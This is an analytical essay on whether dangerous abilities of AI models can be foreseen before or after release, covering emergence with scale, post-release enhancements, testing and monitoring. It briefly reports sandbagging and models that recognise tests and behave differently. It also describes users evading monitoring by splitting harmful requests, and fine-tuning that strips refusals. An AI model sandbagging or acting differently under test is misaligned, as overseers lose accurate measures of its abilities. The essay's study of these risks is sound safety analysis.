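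Whether dangerous abilities appear abruptly is an open question. The documented jumps are in arithmetic, word puzzles and exam questions, and Anderljung and colleagues themselves wrote in 2023 that deployed models did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Dangerous abilities were a practical concern by then, but that does not show they arrived suddenly. The premise is only that dangerous abilities may be among those that jump, which is reasonable because they draw on ordinary skills such as programming and chemistry.

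The problem is in the last step. If the three premises are true, a company about to train a larger model cannot tell which dangerous abilities the model will have. But any jump will have happened by the end of training, and a tester can then give the model the task and see whether it succeeds.

The conclusion about deployed models would follow if developers released them without measuring the new abilities. Some may do so, but then the danger is hard to foresee because the testing was poor. A company that tested thoroughly would find the ability no matter how abruptly it had appeared.

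Scale still matters for an existing model between the end of training and the end of testing. The model has its abilities before anyone has measured them, and a thief could copy its weights. Anderljung and colleagues note that a developer may learn how important it was to keep a model secure only after someone has stolen it. Employees may also use the model before the public does, and Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have more capable systems in-house than they sell.

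If dangerous abilities can emerge suddenly, a predecessor's score of zero is a poor reason to skip testing a new model for them. Testing only for the abilities that the predecessor almost had would save money but could miss others. Proper testing is therefore more expensive, but it can still detect the abilities it covers.

### The argument from untapped capability

Davidson and colleagues supply most of the steps of the other argument, which concerns a single set of weights throughout:

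1. A test score is a lower limit on what a model can do.
2. After release, people find techniques that raise the best score the model can reach.
3. Nobody can set an upper limit on that rise when the model is released.
4. Dangerous tasks are among those that the techniques improve.
5. Many people can apply the techniques, and nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.
6. Therefore, a model that passes its safety tests at release may become dangerous later, and nobody can foresee whether it will.

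The premise about lower limits seems to conflict with what Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. They report that pre-release tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice. A model may have seen the questions during training, or found a shortcut to the right option in a multiple-choice test. In one study, an agent wrote working code, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before it could be used in a real project.

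The objection is right about careless tests, since a model can score higher on questions it has memorised than on new ones. If the questions are new and the scoring is sound, the model really did solve those tasks, and someone using the same method could expect a similar result. The premise is therefore safe as a claim about the tested task. However, a hacking exercise can overstate or understate what the model could do in a real attack. Bengio and colleagues also describe experiments in which models did worse in evaluations than in other settings, which they call "sandbagging". Sandbagging supports the premise, because it means the model's true ability is higher than its score.

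People may already have found the later techniques that matter most. Davidson and colleagues accept that some gains may happen only once. Taking a majority vote and submitting the answer with the highest grade are both obvious ideas, and there may be no much better way to choose among answers. If so, a tester who uses both methods already has most of the gain available from choosing among answers. Davidson and colleagues found repeated progress elsewhere, as new verifiers and agent scaffolds beat earlier ones. Their examples end in 2023, but researchers have since raised the scores of public base models with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which the survey did not include.

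The premise that nobody can set an upper limit is too strong. The 8-billion-weight version of PaLM solved about 4% of school maths problems even with worked examples in the prompt, and nobody expects a better prompt to let it plan a complicated attack. We can be confident about such a model because it is so far below any dangerous level. But a small gain might be enough to make models just below that level dangerous, and those are the models whose release is in doubt.

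A developer can reduce the uncertainty with a worst-case test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, but such a test covers only the methods that exist at the time. Davidson and colleagues suggest that researchers look for an upper limit on the total gain from all enhancements, so that policymakers can better predict how much more dangerous a model might become. The premise is true if it means that nobody has an upper limit that is both reliable and tight enough to show that a model near the danger level will stay below it.

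The evidence that these techniques improve performance on dangerous tasks varies by field. Many techniques are narrow. Access to a calculator, for example, helped Toolformer only with arithmetic tasks. Davidson and colleagues answer that a narrow technique often has a counterpart in another field. Researchers have trained verifiers to grade maths solutions, and someone could train one to grade instructions for biological experiments. Davidson and colleagues also cite an early experiment in which an agent researched a person on the internet and drafted a phishing email tailored to them, although the agent made several critical mistakes.

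The best evidence comes from hacking, where Google's Naptime scaffold improved GPT-4 Turbo's performance. The evidence from biology is weaker, because part of gpt-oss's gain from fine-tuning came from the model no longer refusing to answer. A person with a good plan still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much these barriers hold people back.

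Developers can also filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent a model from developing dangerous abilities, including knowledge about biological threats. Filtering suits models with downloadable weights, because a prompt cannot bring out facts that the weights never held. But a user might supply the missing facts through a search tool or by fine-tuning the model on the removed texts. Researchers have tried limiting what open-weight models know so that they resist harmful fine-tuning, but Bengio and colleagues say this has proved hard to do reliably.

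A company that hosts its own model can better answer the premise about who can apply the techniques. Davidson and colleagues suggest that it could monitor its API traffic for risky enhancements and limit the features a customer can use or the number of requests they can make. If this works well, they say, developers have less need for safety buffers and exhaustive testing.

But monitoring has gaps. Bengio and colleagues describe users who split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions asked in separate conversations. In their example, someone who wants to start a car without the key asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires need to touch. Blocking one company's model also does little if others have similar ones. Anderljung and colleagues note that DeepMind apparently had a model that outperformed GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI announced it,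 and that researchers published an equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, after two years.

Developers can't monitor how people use an open-weight model or shut it off after release. One reply is that later releases soon make an old open-weight model irrelevant. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so someone with a harmful purpose will probably use this year's model instead of improving one from three years ago. This weakens the case against any particular old release, but it doesn't make the public much safer, because a new technique that works on the old model will often work on the newer one too.

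Finding a technique and using it also take different resources. Davidson and colleagues list as an open question who has historically discovered enhancements and what resources they needed. If most discoveries take a skilled team with a large budget, few people will have a new technique at first, but anyone can use it once the team publishes. Copying a better model can be almost as easy as using a published technique. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a leading model.

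### Four objections to the argument as a whole

Developers now train their models to use tools and work through long tasks before release, so outsiders may have little left to add. METR's comparison of commercial and simpler scaffolds supports this for software work. If it were also true of every dangerous task, gains would be predictably small and the argument would fail.

The evidence mainly covers the kinds of work that companies train models hardest to do, though, and gains that are usually small can occasionally be large. Suppose that nine out of ten new techniques add 3 points to a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities and the tenth adds 40. A company that leaves a margin of 15 points will have left enough room for the first nine techniques but will fall 25 points short on the tenth. The objection is a good reason to expect most released models to stay roughly as dangerous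 as their tests suggest, but people may still be unable to tell which model will be the exception.

Others say that the gains are foreseeable because people know what kinds of technique to expect. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues listed fine-tuning, chain-of-thought prompting, external tools, programs that build models into larger systems, and prompts that a model writes itself from examples of inputs and outputs. They also predicted that companies might design tools for models instead of people, which would speed up improvement. Most of the gains since then belong to a category on the list, which supports the view that they are foreseeable.

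With such a list, a tester can try every kind of technique it names before release. But knowing the kind of technique doesn't let her calculate its effect, as the gains from Naptime showed. The objection therefore leaves only the size, timing and target of a gain unforeseeable, but a company needs to know those to decide whether a model near the danger level is safe to release.

Another objection is that the added ability may not belong to the model. When a calculator does the multiplication, the model hasn't become better at multiplying, and the same is true of any reasoning that a scaffold does in program code. Davidson and colleagues face a version of this problem in their measurements. They consider it inappropriate to compare an agent with a larger bare model on tasks that require running code or browsing the web, because a bare model can't do either. If the ability belongs to the scaffold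 and the people who wrote it, it seems wrong to say that the model had untapped capability all along.

For safety, the relevant comparison is between what a person can do with the scaffold alone and with the scaffold and the model together. Naptime helped GPT-3.5 Turbo very little and GPT-4 Turbo a great deal, so the model was contributing something that the scaffold and its developers did not. The complaint is still useful for judging who can cause harm. The danger depends on a few skilled people while a scaffold exists only inside one company, but on anyone who can run it with the right model once it is published.

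The last objection is that abilities emerge with scale. Chain-of-thought prompting helped only the larger PaLM models, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Scale therefore seems to have created the latent ability, and the prompt or the tool only brought it out. Davidson and colleagues similarly predict that new enhancements will become available as models get bigger.

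This objection is largely right about causes. A better prompt cannot bring out an ability that the weights don't support, and much of that support came from scale. But the cause of an ability can differ from the reason nobody foresaw it. By the time the largest PaLM was finished, scale had made its whole contribution, and any tester could have measured the model with every prompt then in use but would still have lacked the better prompt. The objection also doesn't cover all cases, since fine-tuning a smaller model on a stronger model's answers can add abilities that scale had not given the smaller model.

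The thresholds also strengthen the argument from untapped capability. Because of emergence, experiments on small models can understate what a technique does for the largest ones, which is part of why nobody can set an upper limit on a model's capabilities at release.

### Abilities that nobody tested for

Some surprises after release involve tasks the model could do from the start but nobody had tried, so they need neither a larger scale nor a new technique. Anderljung and colleagues include this possibility when they say that exhaustive testing is nearly impossible, and they quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the need to "deploy it to a million people" before discovering some of what a model can do. They also report that a user found, years after GPT-3's release, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made the model malfunction, although anyone with access could have typed it on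 the first day.

For example, suppose that a model does something dangerous in response to one prompt in a million. If fifty testers each write 100 prompts a day for 20 days, they will send 100,000 prompts and have about a 10% chance of seeing it. If a million users each send ten prompts on the day of release, it will happen about ten times that day, although the users may not recognise it.

This explanation fits many stories about discoveries after release at least as well as the argument from untapped capability does. If it accounted for all of them, the remedy would be more testers, more varied questions and a gradual release to small groups of users. Anderljung and colleagues say that such staged releases have been a key way of learning what models can and cannot do.

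With prompts, it can be hard to say whether a gain was missed because nobody had tested for it or because nobody had yet thought of the method. Someone could have typed "Let's think step by step" into GPT-3 in 2020, so in that sense its effect was something nobody had tested. But it was also a general method, since the same sentence improved answers to many kinds of question, and a tester with a list of maths problems would have had no particular reason to add it. Other techniques are clearer cases, because a tester cannot try a scaffold that nobody has written or a model that nobody has fine-tuned, however many questions she asks.

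It is easier to tell whether a surprise came from a new technique or from a lack of testing when testers already look for the danger. Developers test for hacking and biological weapons before release, so lack of a test cannot explain most later surprises in those areas. If a model fails a hacking exercise in March and passes the same exercise with a new scaffold in September, the scaffold made the difference. Lack of testing is most plausible as an explanation for dangers outside the usual categories, which most companies' safety frameworks make little commitment to search for.

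Bengio and colleagues write that models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it, so testers could also miss dangerous abilities when they ask the right question with a suitable technique. To deal with this, testers have to make the test look like ordinary use. A longer list of questions or a better scaffold may not help.

### Three claims about three kinds of model

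People who say that the dangers of AI are unforeseeable may be talking about a model that doesn't exist yet, one that has passed its tests, or one that people already use. The table shows how well each argument supports the claim in each case.

| Model in question | Argument from scale | Argument from untapped capability |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet trained | Good support for abilities nobody has named, and for most abilities more than about a year ahead | Some support, since later techniques add to the uncertainty |
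| Tested and about to be released | Very little support | Good support if the model is near a dangerous level, little if it is far below |
| Already in use | No support | Good support for open weights, less if the developer hosts the model and keeps testing |

A developer has some control over how much a model it hasn't yet trained can surprise it. If it follows the advice to avoid large jumps between generations, each new model will be close enough to the last for forecasts like Snell and colleagues' to help. But those forecasts measure distance in pretraining compute, and more of the progress now comes from later stages, so two models with the same pretraining compute can differ a great deal. The case from scale was easier to make when most progress came from bigger training runs.

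Once a model has passed its tests, almost all of the case for unforeseeable danger rests on the argument from untapped capability, and the consequences of a mistake depend on how the developer plans to release the model. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will find a dangerous use within two years. It might reasonably host the model for a small group of customers with good monitoring, but to publish the weights, it must be willing to accept the whole 5% risk.

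After release, millions of users try things that no tester thought of, so over time the model becomes less likely to have undiscovered abilities that an ordinary question would reveal. Researchers also try each new technique on popular models, and every gain they find reduces the remaining overhang. A model that many people have studied for two years is therefore probably closer to its limit than one released last week, although nobody can measure how close.

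The developer of a hosted model can act on that evidence. When the weights are public, the developer can still publish a warning, but the people most likely to misuse the model have no reason to heed it. The remaining protection has to come from outside the model, for example from controls on the reagents needed to make a biological weapon, which Bengio and colleagues count among the layers of defence.
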